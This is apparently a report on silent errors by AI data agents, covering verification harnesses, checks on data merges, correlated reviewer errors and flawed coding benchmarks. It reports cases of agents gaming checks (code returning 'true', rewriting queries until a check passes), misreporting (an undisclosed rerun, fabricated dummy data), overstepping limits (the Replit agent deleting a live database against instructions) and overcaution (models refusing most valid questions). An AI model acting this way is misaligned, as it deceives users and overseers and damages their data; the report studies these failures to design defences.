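The agent chooses from eight types of operation, called typed operators. They include loading a table, inspecting a column, running an SQL query and submitting an answer. For a query, the agent has to name the input tables and the result. RADAR then records the result's columns and number of rows so later checks can refer to them.

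One check concerns filters. Suppose the agent asks for rows where the country is "United States", but the column contains only "USA" and "Canada". The query would run and return nothing. RADAR rejects it beforehand and shows the agent the values that do occur. However, it does this only after listing every value in the column, because "United States" might appear further down a table that the agent has only previewed. The listing counts as complete if

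0 < *d* ≤ *τ* and |*L*| = |set(*L*)| = *d*

Here *d* is the number of different non-empty values in the column, *L* is the list that RADAR has obtained, and *τ* is the maximum number of values it will list. The second part of the condition requires *L* to contain exactly *d* values, with no duplicates. A column with a million different customer names would exceed *τ*, so RADAR would not catch a misspelled name.

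Another check deals with the 25-row table. If a query combines two multi-row tables without a pairing condition, RADAR prompts the agent to supply one or confirm that it wants every combination. In the ranking task, the agent responded by pairing the entries by rank.

When an unusual result could be correct, RADAR lets the agent decide what to do. An empty list of overdue invoices, for example, may mean that everyone has paid. If a query runs but returns no rows, RADAR examines the filter values and join keys and sends the agent a diagnosis.

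RADAR also helped with the lost year, but no rule rejected the inner join. The agent had inspected the data, and RADAR had kept the output, which revealed the missing year. If the agent hadn't inspected the data, the record would have contained less evidence of the error.

The same limits would apply to the payment example. Merge (c) counts customer 101's payments twice, but its join has a proper key, so it passes the rule about pairing conditions. RADAR would record seven rows for five payments, but the agent would still have to recognise that as a problem. Merge (d) gives customer 105's $30 to customer 104, who exists and has a valid number, so the checks described here would not reject it.

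### Fewer silent errors, mostly in transformations

With the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, RADAR made 28.6% fewer silent errors than DS-STAR. It also delivered more results, so it didn't achieve the reduction by refusing difficult tasks:

| Outcome | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Silent errors in 1,054 tasks | 405 | 289 |
| Tasks without a delivered result | 84 | 24 |
| Silent errors, share of delivered tasks | 41.8% | 28.1% |
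| – wrong scope or selection | 17.6% | 15.6% |
| – wrong transformation | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| – calculation, output and fabricated data together | 11.8% | 8.8% |

Transformation errors fell from about 120 with DS-STAR to about 38 with RADAR, which explains most of the improvement. Errors of scope or selection barely changed, falling from about 171 to 161, so their share of silent errors rose from 42% to 56%.

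The checks worked only with a good search of the source files. RADAR normally starts by retrieving relevant tables and passages and recording which parts of each file it has examined. When Yan and colleagues removed this step but kept the checks, silent errors rose to 409, about as many as DS-STAR made. When they kept the search but switched off the checks, there were 377. A firm that adds similar rules to an agent that doesn't search its files well may therefore see little benefit.

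KramaBench also has scores from human experts, which bear on the parity argument. The experts averaged 0.768, RADAR 0.723 and DS-STAR 0.484. With a different model, GPT-5.6 Luna, RADAR reached 0.738. RADAR came fairly close to the experts overall on these tasks, but the results varied by subject. With DeepSeek's model, it did better than the experts on wildfire data (0.809 against 0.662) and much worse on biomedical data (0.667 against 1.000). The parity argument also depends on whether the experts' mistakes were silent too, which the scores don't show.

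RADAR's developers ran these comparisons themselves. On the easy DABStep questions, RADAR got 80.6% correct and DS-STAR got 86.1%, so RADAR's added complexity doesn't always help.

### Why the wrong records are hard to detect

RADAR's checks compare the agent's choices with the data. A faulty join is often visible there, for example as too many rows or a key that matches nothing. A wrong selection may be undetectable this way, because the wrong records can be as real and well formed as the right ones.

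Suppose a manager asks for last quarter's revenue from active customers. The program uses the calendar quarter, but the firm's financial year starts in February. The table contains both sets of dates, so a filter for either one runs without an error. "Active" is also ambiguous, because the table may record both who has a contract and who has bought something recently. Software can confirm that a column called "status" exists, but not that the manager meant that column.

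When Yan and colleagues gave RADAR exactly the files it needed, its KramaBench score rose only from 0.723 to 0.747. Most of the lost marks therefore came from what the agent did with the files rather than from failing to find the right ones.

The checks also don't cover every operation. RADAR skips a rule if the rule can't handle the form of the query, or if the record doesn't contain enough evidence. This avoids false alarms, but some errors that a rule could catch in principle will go undetected.

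*Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, by Chen and Arifuzzaman, traces silent failures in data preparation to wrong assumptions that agents make early on. Their benchmark separates discovering a hazard in the data from handling it correctly. The distinction is useful for merge (a), in which the program treated 1,500 cents as $1,500. Almost any current model can divide by 100 when told that a column is in cents. Detecting that the units might differ is harder, and a model that misses this has no reason to request clarification.

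Written definitions would let software check for some of these errors. If the firm specifies that quarters start in February and that "active" means a purchase within 90 days, a program can test both conditions. But this helps only with ambiguities that somebody has anticipated.

### Right answers from wrong computations

A faulty program can also give a correct answer. Suppose a query should exclude trial accounts but lacks that filter. If no trial customer bought anything this month, the total is right, but it will be wrong next month if one of them buys something. The query would have passed a test that compared only the first month's total with the expected value.

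*Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* measures how often this happens. The researchers gave Claude Haiku 4.5 100 questions about databases and asked for an SQL query in three ways: directly, after a short summary of the planned steps, or after a structured plan that listed the tables, filters and join keys. Software compared each query's result with the correct result. It also compared the query's operations, such as its joins and groupings, with those of a reference query. The three conditions together produced 300 queries:

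| Result | Computation passed the check | Computation failed the check |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 31 | 35 |
| Wrong answer | 91 | 143 |

More than half of the 66 right answers came from computations that failed the check. This probably overstates the problem, because two different queries can be equivalent, and the software flags a query when it can't establish equivalence. The researchers warn against reading the figure as the share of programs that are wrong. There are also too few answers to show which way of asking is best. Among right answers, asking for a structured plan first gave the lowest share of computations that failed the check (11 of 24), but the uncertainty ranges for all three conditions overlap widely.

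More often, the computation passed the check but the answer was wrong, which happened in 91 cases. The study suggests several explanations, including problems in the data, an ambiguous question, or a reference answer based on only one of several reasonable interpretations. The check may also have missed real faults, since it tests only for major differences in structure.

Of the study's 234 wrong answers, 183 (78%) came from queries that ran without an error message. The other 51 came from queries that failed to run. The study used a small model and a deliberately simple setup, so its accuracy of 20–24% doesn't indicate how accurate current systems are. But its share of failures without an error message is similar to the 69.8% in the audit of DS-STAR, although the two studies used different models and tasks.

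### When repeated runs agree

Models can make the same mistake every time they run an analysis, so comparing repeated runs exposes only random errors. Wu, Fu and colleagues tested this in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026), using a published dataset on 7,802 eyes treated for macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 work in three modes, from ordinary chat to largely independent work on a computer, and repeated each task three times in separate sessions. An experienced analyst then compared the results with the original study and read the code wherever the numbers differed.

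Seventeen runs completed a statistical analysis. Their main survival estimates, which describe how long patients took to reach a given level of vision, were nearly identical, but other parts of the analyses contained errors, for example in the formulas or in the rules for which patients belonged in a group. Independent repetitions within each mode reproduced the same errors, so someone who compared the three runs in a mode might have taken their agreement as confirmation that the analysis was correct.

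The agent chose suitable methods in all nine statistical plans it drafted, but the quality of a plan didn't predict whether the code was correct. A reviewer who approves the plan without checking the code could therefore miss coding errors.

The agent's written reports mostly matched its results, but in one case the analysis crashed and the agent reran it without disclosing this. Of 17 narrative summaries, eight were fully satisfactory, and two runs produced clinically important errors. This was a pilot study with one model and one dataset, but the original authors' data and code gave it an unusually good standard for comparison.

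Changing the data can reveal more than repeating an identical run. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues argue that agents can reach over-optimistic conclusions that users find hard to detect. They propose altering the data in reasonable ways to see whether the agent can tell a real pattern from noise. For instance, someone could shuffle the column of outcomes to remove any link with the treatment. If the agent still reports that the treatment works, its original conclusion deserves little trust. A tester could check a merge in a similar way, by removing a customer from one file and seeing whether the agent reports that customer's payments as unmatched or assigns them to somebody else.

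### Made-up data and made-up explanations

Agents sometimes create the data that an analysis is missing. Gendreau-Distler, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Automating High Energy Physics Data Analysis with LLM-Powered Agents*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro carry out three stages of an analysis of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle. One instance of the model gave instructions and reviewed the results, and another wrote the code. Each stage had 219 runs:

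| Stage | Failed runs | Failures classified as dummy data |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the data | 93 | 15 |
| Separating signal from background | 25 | 4 |
| Sorting events into categories | 57 | 4 |

Dummy data is placeholder data that lets a program run without the real input. It accounted for 23 of the 175 failures, or 3.5% of all 657 runs. These counts are approximate because another model read the logs and assigned each failure to a single category. If an agent created dummy data after losing track of a file, the model might have classified the failure as a missing file.

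Programmers routinely use placeholder data to test code before the real data arrive. It becomes a hallucinated error when the agent presents results from it as an analysis of the real data. A program that reads invented measurements can produce normal-looking charts and averages, so readers may not be able to tell from the output alone where the numbers came from.

The physicists found the failures by comparing every output with a reference solution, which someone analysing new data wouldn't have. In at least one published log, from a run with Claude Sonnet, the reviewing model missed the failure. The code ran without an error message, the reviewing model approved it after one attempt, and the system recorded a success. The comparison then failed because the program had produced five category boundaries instead of the reference's four. According to Gendreau-Distler and colleagues, the reference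 program started from a value that the agent's program had left out.

The best-known report of fabricated records comes from July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He said that the agent had deleted a live database despite instructions to change nothing, filled a database with invented people, and wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the lost data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and called it unacceptable. The other details rest mainly on Lemkin's account, and a single case can't show how often agents do this. The case does illustrate that a table full of invented records may also keep anyone from noticing that the real ones are gone.

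A model can also turn an error message into a convincing story. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) is a case study of a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as writing daily summaries for its owner. One night, a malformed character in text from the web cut short a request to a model, and the request failed. A logging function then wrote the error messages where the next step expected findings from the owner's notes. The model at that step, which had instructions to look for patterns, wrote an analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the system sent it to the owner as a routine digest.

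The study calls this "fail-plausible" and documents four such incidents in eight weeks. In another incident, the system gave a model a list of real research papers related to the owner's project. The model wrote that the project had been released to the public and gave a version number that existed only in an internal file. The inputs were accurate this time, but the model had no information about what they were for.

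The same thing could happen in a merge. If a request for a company's details fails and "Error 400" ends up in the description column, a model that sorts companies by industry may still choose an industry. Ordinary software would more likely leave the cell unclassified. Keeping error messages out of the data prevents this. In the Hugging Face incident, the most important repair changed one line so that error messages were sent elsewhere.

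According to the study, a person reading the assistant's output discovered roughly 70% of its silent failures, while its 4,286 automated tests found almost none. That comparison understates what the tests catch, because any fault they caught never became a silent failure and so was not counted. The study also covers only one system, which its author owns and operates, and an AI model helped write the incident reports and drafted the paper. The frequencies may not apply to other systems, but the chain of events behind the false crisis is specific enough to be a useful warning.

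### Agents that answer despite a warning

Even when an agent can see an error, it may not tell the user. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) examines agents that get their data through APIs, the interfaces programs use to request data from each other. In a silent API failure, the reply is marked as successful and has the right format, but the number in it is wrong.

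The researchers attached warnings to suspect replies. The agents expressed less confidence after a warning, and many mentioned it. Even so, 70.1% of their answers after a warning were wrong, because they tended to give a number anyway. This fits the argument by Kalai and colleagues that training rewards guessing over admitting ignorance.

A short instruction that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" reduced the share of wrong answers to 18.2%. Some models gave no wrong answers, but one was still wrong 59% of the time. The instruction had no effect without the warning, so agents needed both a reason to doubt the number and permission not to report it.

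Having the harness withhold the suspect number from the agent worked best. Only 1.7% of answers were then wrong, and no model exceeded 4%. But the agent usually can't supply the right number, so the user gets no answer and somebody has to find the correct figure another way. Withholding also requires a reliable check. Rules the system had learned from examples could be wrong, so for those the researchers let the harness warn but not withhold.

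## How a verification loop is designed

A harness can withhold a suspect result only if it has a check to run and a rule for what happens when the check fails. A verification loop combines the two. For the payment merge, it could work as follows:

1. A person states the requirements, for example that every payment keeps its customer number.
2. The model writes a merging program.
3. The harness runs the program on a copy of the files.
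4. The harness checks the result against each requirement.
5. If the result passes every check, the harness accepts it.
6. If it fails and the model has attempts left, the harness returns the evidence, the model revises the program, and the loop resumes at step 3.
7. If it fails and no attempts are left, the harness refuses to release the result or passes the case to a person.

### What each step needs

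Somebody who knows what the table is for has to supply the requirements. A firm can look for gaps in them by running its checks on tables it knows are wrong, such as merges (a) to (d).

The harness should use a copy of the files because a failed attempt may already have changed something. Repeating a request is also risky if it does more than read data. One method in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* sent every request twice in case the first reply was wrong, and on average it repeated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run. The program also needs to record which payment each amount came from, since some checks depend on it.

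The model shouldn't be able to edit the checks or the source files. StrongDM's agents passed narrow tests with code that just returned "true". A model merging data could similarly satisfy a rule about customer numbers by changing 105 to 104 in the payment file.

Feedback to the model needs to identify which check failed and on which rows. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) measured how feedback affected ten coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each agent worked through chains of 20 programming requests, in which each request built on the agent's own earlier code, and hidden tests graded every request. Without feedback, the agents completed 51% of the chains on average. The figure rose to 59% when they received a message after each failed request saying only that verification had failed, and could then attempt one repair.

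Two of the models also received this bare message after every failed repair. They had fixed about 30% of their mistakes after one round and 54–59% after eight, but no round after the fourth added more than three percentage points. One message naming the failing tests worked about as well as three rounds of the bare message. For merge (d), a useful message would be "the fifth payment has customer number 105 but appears under 104."

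This suggests a limit of three or four attempts, though the best limit for a merge may differ. The harness should also repeat every check after each revision, because a repair can break something else. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, the repair rounds added three to nine percentage points to the share of chains in which working code stopped working.

Early checks prevent further errors. A request failed about twice as often when the code it built on contained an undetected mistake. Requests that followed a mistake were also harder, but even the same requests failed 9–19 percentage points less often when they started from correct code. Once an agent had repaired its mistake, the next request was no more likely to fail than usual. A merge should therefore include a check after each step, so that album lengths in the wrong unit, for example, are caught before record matching starts.

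If the model runs out of attempts, rejecting its result keeps a bad table out of use. Passing the case to a person makes sense if that person knows, or can find out, something the files don't contain. The harness can also split the table, accepting the $140 that belongs to known customers and sending the $30 from customer 105 to a clerk.

### Seven checks on the four wrong merges

Suppose that the firm's customers never pay more than $1,000 at a time, and that its bank statement shows that the five payments total $170. Seven common checks would then give these results:

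| Check | (a) Cents read as dollars | (b) Only matched rows kept | (c) Contact table duplicates 101 | (d) Payment of 105 given to 104 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types and ranges: each payment is a number up to $1,000 | caught | missed | missed | missed |
| Unique keys: no customer number repeats in a table joined to the payments | missed | missed | caught | missed |
| Row counts: four customers and five payments, before and after | missed | caught | caught | missed |
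| Control total: assigned and unmatched payments add up to $170 | caught | caught | caught | missed |
| Tracing: every payment appears once, under its own customer number or as unmatched | missed | caught | caught | caught |
| Round trip: the merge can reproduce the payment file | missed | caught | caught | caught |
| Second program: an independent version gives the same table | caught, unless it shares the error | caught, unless it shares the error | caught, unless it shares the error | caught, unless it shares the error |

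A type check finds text in a column of numbers, such as an error message in place of an amount. All four merges contain proper numbers, so they all pass this check. The range check catches merge (a) only because $1,500 is above this firm's limit.

The check for unique keys has to examine the tables that go into the join. In merge (c), the contact table lists customer 101 twice, but the finished table has only one row for 101 because the program has added up the payments, so a check of the finished table would find nothing wrong. A row count of the finished table would also miss the error, because it has the expected four customers. A count straight after the join shows seven payment rows instead of five.

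Control totals have to include unmatched payments. The correct merge assigns only $140, so a rule requiring assigned payments to total $170 would reject the correct table and accept merge (d). The $170 should also come from outside the merging program, because a program that reads cents as dollars would calculate the payment file's total as $1,655. Merge (a) assigns $1,625 and leaves $30 unmatched, which adds up to the same total, so the check would pass despite the error.

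Merge (d) has four customers, five payments and a total of $170, so it passes the row count and the control total. Tracing catches it with a rule for each payment *p*:

- if number(*p*) is in the customer file, then row(*p*) = number(*p*)
- otherwise, *p* goes on the unmatched list

Number(*p*) is the customer number in the payment file, and row(*p*) is the customer the merge assigns the payment to. For the last payment, number(*p*) is 105 and row(*p*) is 104, so the merge breaks the rule. Tracing misses merge (a) because the 1,500 comes from the right payment and belongs to the right customer.

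The rule is this simple only because the two files share a customer number. Without one, a matcher might link "KL Technologies" to "Kim & Lee Technologies", and a trace would show which rows it linked but not whether both names refer to the same firm.

Values are harder to trace when a model has written the table directly and left no record of their sources. *Finding Support for Tabular LLM Outputs* (Fan, Shraga and Miller, 2024) describes software that searches a collection of tables for each combination of key and value and counts how many tables support it. In the paper's example, a model's table swapped two figures from the source, giving Google's workforce as 7% white and 51% Black. A search for the numbers alone would have missed the error, because both were in the source.

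Fan and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 the source tables and asked it to correct four tables it had generated. The share of columns with any support rose for one table, stayed the same for another and fell for two, in one case from 90% to 50%. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but the result is a reason to trace a model's corrections as well as its first attempt.

A round trip works only if the merge keeps the individual payments, because nobody can tell from a total of $100 that customer 101 paid $40 and $60. If it does, rebuilding the payment file exposes the missing payment in (b), the duplicates in (c) and the changed customer number in (d). In merge (a), the reverse step would write 1,500 back into the file, which matches the original.

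None of these checks can establish whether customer 105 is a mistyped 104. The trace proves that nothing in the files supports the link, but the link could still be right. Customer 105 may be new and missing from the customer file, or somebody may have typed 105 instead of 104. Both explanations fit the files equally well, so another check or another model reading the same files can't settle the question. The bank's record of who sent the $30 or a call to customer 104 might settle it. If 104 did make the payment, merge (d) was right by luck, and the firm should record the correction in a separate file so that the trace has a source for the link.

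### A loop for silent API failures

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* tests much of such a loop, though the faults were in the data source rather than in a merge. Agents had to find how many of the 400 invented records in a catalogue met two or three conditions, such as being a tumour sample that had passed quality control. The catalogue returned only a number, so the agents couldn't read the records to check it. In faulty runs it might ignore a condition, report at most five matches or treat "and" as "or". Every reply looked successful, and asking again gave the same wrong number.

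Seven open models each attempted 36 questions, twice under each of six kinds of fault and twice without a fault. With no protection, they gave a wrong number in 74.0% of the runs with a fault.

The researchers' system, SilentGuard, looks for faults by sending extra queries and comparing the counts:

records with A and B + records with A but not B = records with A

Suppose there are 120 tumour samples, of which 90 passed quality control. The catalogue should return 90 for those that passed and 30 for the others, which add up to 120. If it doesn't apply the quality-control condition, it returns 120 both times, and the sum is 240. The study calls this an exact check because the two counts add up to the total for any catalogue that applies the conditions correctly.

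The check assumes that every record either meets a condition or doesn't. A sample with a blank in the quality column may fall into neither group, and the equation fails even though the catalogue works. Merged tables often have many blank cells, so checking them would require a third count for the blanks.

The researchers also tried a judge model, which rated each reply as trustworthy or suspect. In some runs the judge saw the results of the extra queries, and in others it saw only the question and the reply. The judge's verdict either went to the agent as advice or made the harness block the number. The table gives the share of wrong answers in faulty runs:

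| | Verdict goes to the agent as advice | Harness blocks suspect numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge sees only the question and reply | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| Judge also sees the extra counts | 71.2% | 6.1% |

Blocking alone achieved little, because a wrong count looks like a right one and the judge had no evidence against it. Giving the judge extra counts as evidence, without blocking, achieved just as little. The judge flagged 82.4% of faulty runs and 13.9% of fault-free runs, but the agent still reported the suspect number in 77.4% of flagged runs.

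### Whether the agent or the harness decides

If the agent decides what to do about a failed check, the result depends on the model and its instructions. Letting the agent answer "cannot be determined" made warnings far more effective for some of the open models than for others. Newer models also varied. With a warning and the same permission, GPT-5.6 Sol answered wrongly in 2.3% of faulty runs and GPT-5.6 Luna in 45.1%. A firm relying on this method would have to retest it whenever it changed models.

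Telling the GPT-5.6 models to run the check themselves made them too cautious. They gave wrong answers in only 4.5% of faulty runs, but the share of fault-free questions they answered correctly fell from 92.1% to 20.4%. When SilentGuard ran the same check and withheld the numbers that failed it, each GPT-5.6 model gave wrong answers in at most 1.4% of faulty runs, and they answered 98.1% of the fault-free questions correctly.

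The harness also needs strict rules about what it accepts instead. One version accepted only numbers that had passed the check but left the failed number visible. Some agents then changed the query until a number passed, even if the new query answered a different question. This accounted for 130 of that version's 266 wrong answers with the open models. SilentGuard removes the failed number and rejects a count from a query with fewer conditions than the agent has already used. A merging agent might similarly drop the payments that break a rule, so a trace should require every payment to appear somewhere.

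Automatic repair tries to give the user an answer instead of withholding a number. The researchers tested a version that recalculated failed counts by another route. On the faults it was designed for, it gave the right number in 57.3% of runs and a wrong one in 3.0%. They then wrote six new kinds of fault and ran 216 tests without a model. The repair version returned 79 correct counts and 102 wrong ones, and it marked 49 of its wrong repairs as verified. SilentGuard returned 41 correct counts and 53 wrong ones, and gave no number in the other 122 tests.

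SilentGuard also leaves more questions unanswered. If a quarter of runs are faulty, the researchers estimate that unprotected agents answer 90% of questions and get 24.6% of those answers wrong, while agents with SilentGuard answer 67% and get 3.3% wrong. Per 1,000 questions, SilentGuard prevents about 200 wrong answers and leaves 230 more questions unanswered. This is probably worthwhile for invoices but may not be for a rough market estimate.

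A rejected request can still lead to the right answer if the agent learns how to correct it. Of 15 public research APIs, 11 failed silently in at least one test. A gene database, for example, returned 37,885 records instead of 1,567 when the request misnamed the species filter. When agents used documentation with one such wrong name for nine of the APIs, 89.8% of their answers were wrong. A simple rule that rejected any filter name missing from the API's published list cut this to 21.0%. Correct answers rose from 3.5% to 70.8% because agents could rewrite the rejected query.

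SilentGuard's main limit is that it compares the API's answers only with each other. When the researchers built an API that gave false but consistent counts, the check caught at most 2.8% of them. Detecting such errors requires an independent source, such as a bank statement. The low error rates also apply only to faults the check was designed to detect. Many merging errors, especially false links between similar names, can't be tested with an equation.

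### How many alarms are real

How far to trust an alarm depends on how common faults are, as well as on the quality of the check. If *r* is the share of runs that are faulty, the judge's flag rates give:

share of alarms that are true = 0.824*r* / (0.824*r* + 0.139(1 − *r*))

For 1,000 runs, this works out as follows:

| | 25% of runs faulty | 1% of runs faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs | 250 | 10 |
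| Faulty runs flagged | 206 | 8 |
| Fault-free runs flagged | 104 | 138 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 66% | 6% |

The judge is equally good in both cases. But when faults are rare, even a modest false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real ones, because most runs are fault-free. If a person needed ten minutes to investigate each alarm, the 146 alarms in the last column would take about 24 hours and reveal eight faults.

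Reducing the judge's false alarms would help more than making it more sensitive. Even if it flagged all ten faulty runs, only 7% of its alarms would be correct. If it kept its current sensitivity but flagged only 1% of fault-free runs, about 45% would be correct. Exact checks are useful here because they rarely raise false alarms. SilentGuard's count check raised none on the fault-free questions.

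False alarms do less harm when they go back to a model than when they go to a person. Cuadron and Gupta randomly rejected some correct work from two models, and about 98% of the needless repairs left the code working. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered the share of completed chains by at most two percentage points, but rejecting half of them removed most of the loop's benefit. A loop can therefore use a fairly sensitive check to request revisions, but it needs a more precise one to decide which cases go to a person.

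### Models that review their own work

Without outside evidence, even recent models are poor at recognising faulty work. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models each review 2,180 pieces of code, half of them wrong. The four Claude models and three others were lenient and accepted 77–95% of the wrong code. The three GPT models were strict and rejected 41–58% of the correct code. Overall, the reviewers were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These were hard cases, since an agent had already submitted each faulty piece as finished, but they are also the cases a loop needs a reviewer for.

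Models also correct an error less often when it is in their own output than when the same error appears to be someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) calls this shortfall a blind spot and measured it at 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) cites an average of 64.5% for 14 open models, and reports that adding the word "Wait" after the model's output reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. These models could evidently recognise many of their errors but didn't look for them. Newer models may look for their errors more often.

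A second check doesn't catch an error if it relies on the same assumption that caused the error. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 programs for engineering simulations that agents had submitted as finished but that failed an independent test. In 71 cases (28.5%), the program and the agent's own reference calculation shared an error or an untested assumption. In merge (a), a model that misreads 1,500 cents as $1,500 would also use $1,655 as the expected total of the payments, so its check would confirm the mistake.

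It's better to derive the checks from the requirements before the merging program is written, or in a new session that doesn't include the program. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) found that tests a model writes after faulty code often repeat the fault, and that they detect significantly fewer errors than tests it writes independently.

### When two checks miss the same errors

Adding a second check is less effective if it misses the same errors as the first. Suppose check A misses 20% of wrong tables and check B misses 10%. It is tempting to multiply these rates and conclude that only 2% get past both. The correct formula is:

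P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A misses)

The last term equals 10% only if the two checks' errors are independent. If B misses only tables that A also misses, 10% of wrong tables get past both checks, and A adds nothing to B.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) describes an experiment that falls between these extremes. It used 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. A new session of Claude found 56 of the errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, so their miss rates were 62.7% and 57.3%. If their misses had been independent, about 54 errors (36%) would have escaped both models, but 65 did.

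Claude and GPT-5.4 together still found more errors than two sessions of Claude, 85 compared with 64. But two sessions of GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come partly from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. Song is also cautious about the numbers, because software matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors and nobody checked the matches by hand.

Reviewer models can hallucinate too. GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models reported 1,995 findings that matched no planted error, and 136 of these apparently claimed that a real feature or tool didn't exist. If a loop returned such a finding to the merging model, that model could replace a working function.

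A better model isn't necessarily a more independent checker. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models made more similar errors, as did models from the same developer. Song reports that on one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with the 0.1–0.3 it cites as typical for human forecasters.

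Programs written by different models also tend to fail the same tests. If two programs fail *F*₁ and *F*₂ of *T* tests and their failures are independent, they should share about *F*₁*F*₂/*T* failures. For example, two programs that each fail 10 of 100 tests should share about one failure. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared programs by 12 models for 224 problems and found far more shared failures than this. A majority vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When the same model wrote every version, voting achieved less than 30% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed.

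Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, looked for the causes of shared failures. They repeated a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 people separately wrote a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, but used coding agents to write 48 versions. At least two versions failed together on 429 of a million random inputs, compared with 115 expected by chance. Many versions contained the same geometrical mistake, using the circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them. Others were based on the same reading of an ambiguous passage in the specification.

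Voting still reduced failures. Groups of three programs failed on an average of 131 inputs, compared with 387 for single programs, mainly because the vote overruled a few very poor versions. A vote can't overrule a mistake that two of the three programs share. The programs written by people in the 1986 experiment also failed together more often than expected by chance, so having a person write the second program doesn't guarantee independent errors either.

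For the payment merge, a second program written by another model could easily read 1,500 as dollars too, because it would work from the same file. Checks that draw on different evidence are less likely to fail together. The bank total check misses only merge (d) and the trace misses only merge (a), so together they catch all four.

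## What passing tests and proofs show about generated code

The most common automatic check on model-written code is a test, which runs the code on some input and compares the output with an expected value. The expected value is a test oracle, the term for whatever determines whether an output is correct. If the test passes, the output matches the expected value, but both may be wrong, and the code may still fail on other inputs. How strongly a pass supports the code's correctness therefore depends largely on where the expected values came from.

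### A test with the same mistake as the program

Suppose a firm wants to know how many days late each payment arrived. Its British branch writes the day before the month, so 03/04/2026 means 3 April. A model that assumes the American order might write this function and test:

```python
from datetime import datetime

def days_late(due, paid):
    order = "%m/%d/%Y"  # month first
    return (datetime.strptime(paid, order) - datetime.strptime(due, order)).days

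assert days_late("03/04/2026", "05/04/2026") == 61
```

An invoice was due on 3 April, and the customer paid on 5 April, two days late. The function swaps the day and month, so it reads the dates as 4 March and 4 May and returns 61 days. The model made the same swap when it worked out the expected value, so the test passes, and further tests written this way would pass too. Someone at the branch would expose the mistake immediately by taking one real invoice and writing down "two days" as the expected result.

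The firm might also find the mistake by luck. If a customer pays on 25/04/2026, the function reads 25 as the month and stops with an error. But a model that fixes the crash might make the function read dates day-first only when the month would otherwise be impossible. Dates from the 13th onwards would then be right and most earlier ones in the same column wrong, with no error message.

### Tests that reject correct code or accept wrong code

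People also make mistakes in tests, even those the whole industry relies on. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a problem description and the code from before the developers fixed the problem. Hidden tests then check whether the model's change to the code solves the problem without breaking anything else.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 82 tasks (59.4%), about 16% of the whole benchmark. In one, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentioned, so a correct patch failed if it used another name. In another, the description covered one bug but the tests covered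 three, because the original developers had fixed all three together.

Both faults make tests reject correct code. The audit is much weaker evidence about tests that accept wrong code, because OpenAI looked only at tasks that o3 often failed, and a test that is too lenient makes a task look solved.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew that advice after auditing it as well. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Agents then investigated these under a researcher's supervision, and 200 counted as broken. Human engineers, five for each task, put the number at 249. OpenAI's overall estimate is that about 30% of the tasks are broken, with four main faults:

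| Fault | Effect |
|---|---|
| Tests demand a detail of implementation that the description doesn't mention | Correct code fails |
| The description omits a requirement that the tests enforce | Correct code fails |
| The description points to the wrong behaviour | Code that follows the description fails |
| Tests check too little of the requested feature | Incomplete code passes |

The last fault, lenient tests, matters most to anyone relying on generated code. The engineers considered it the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents, so the agents may be worse at noticing missing tests. The true share could be higher, because the filter relied partly on failed attempts, and lenient tests produce few of those. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, one person's audit of the full set, gives a lower total of 15–24%, but it counts only tasks that are impossible to solve as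 written.

### Maintainers' verdicts on patches that passed

If tests are incomplete, people who know the software should find faults in code that passes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) with four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts. It gave them 296 patches written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a patch came from a person or a model.

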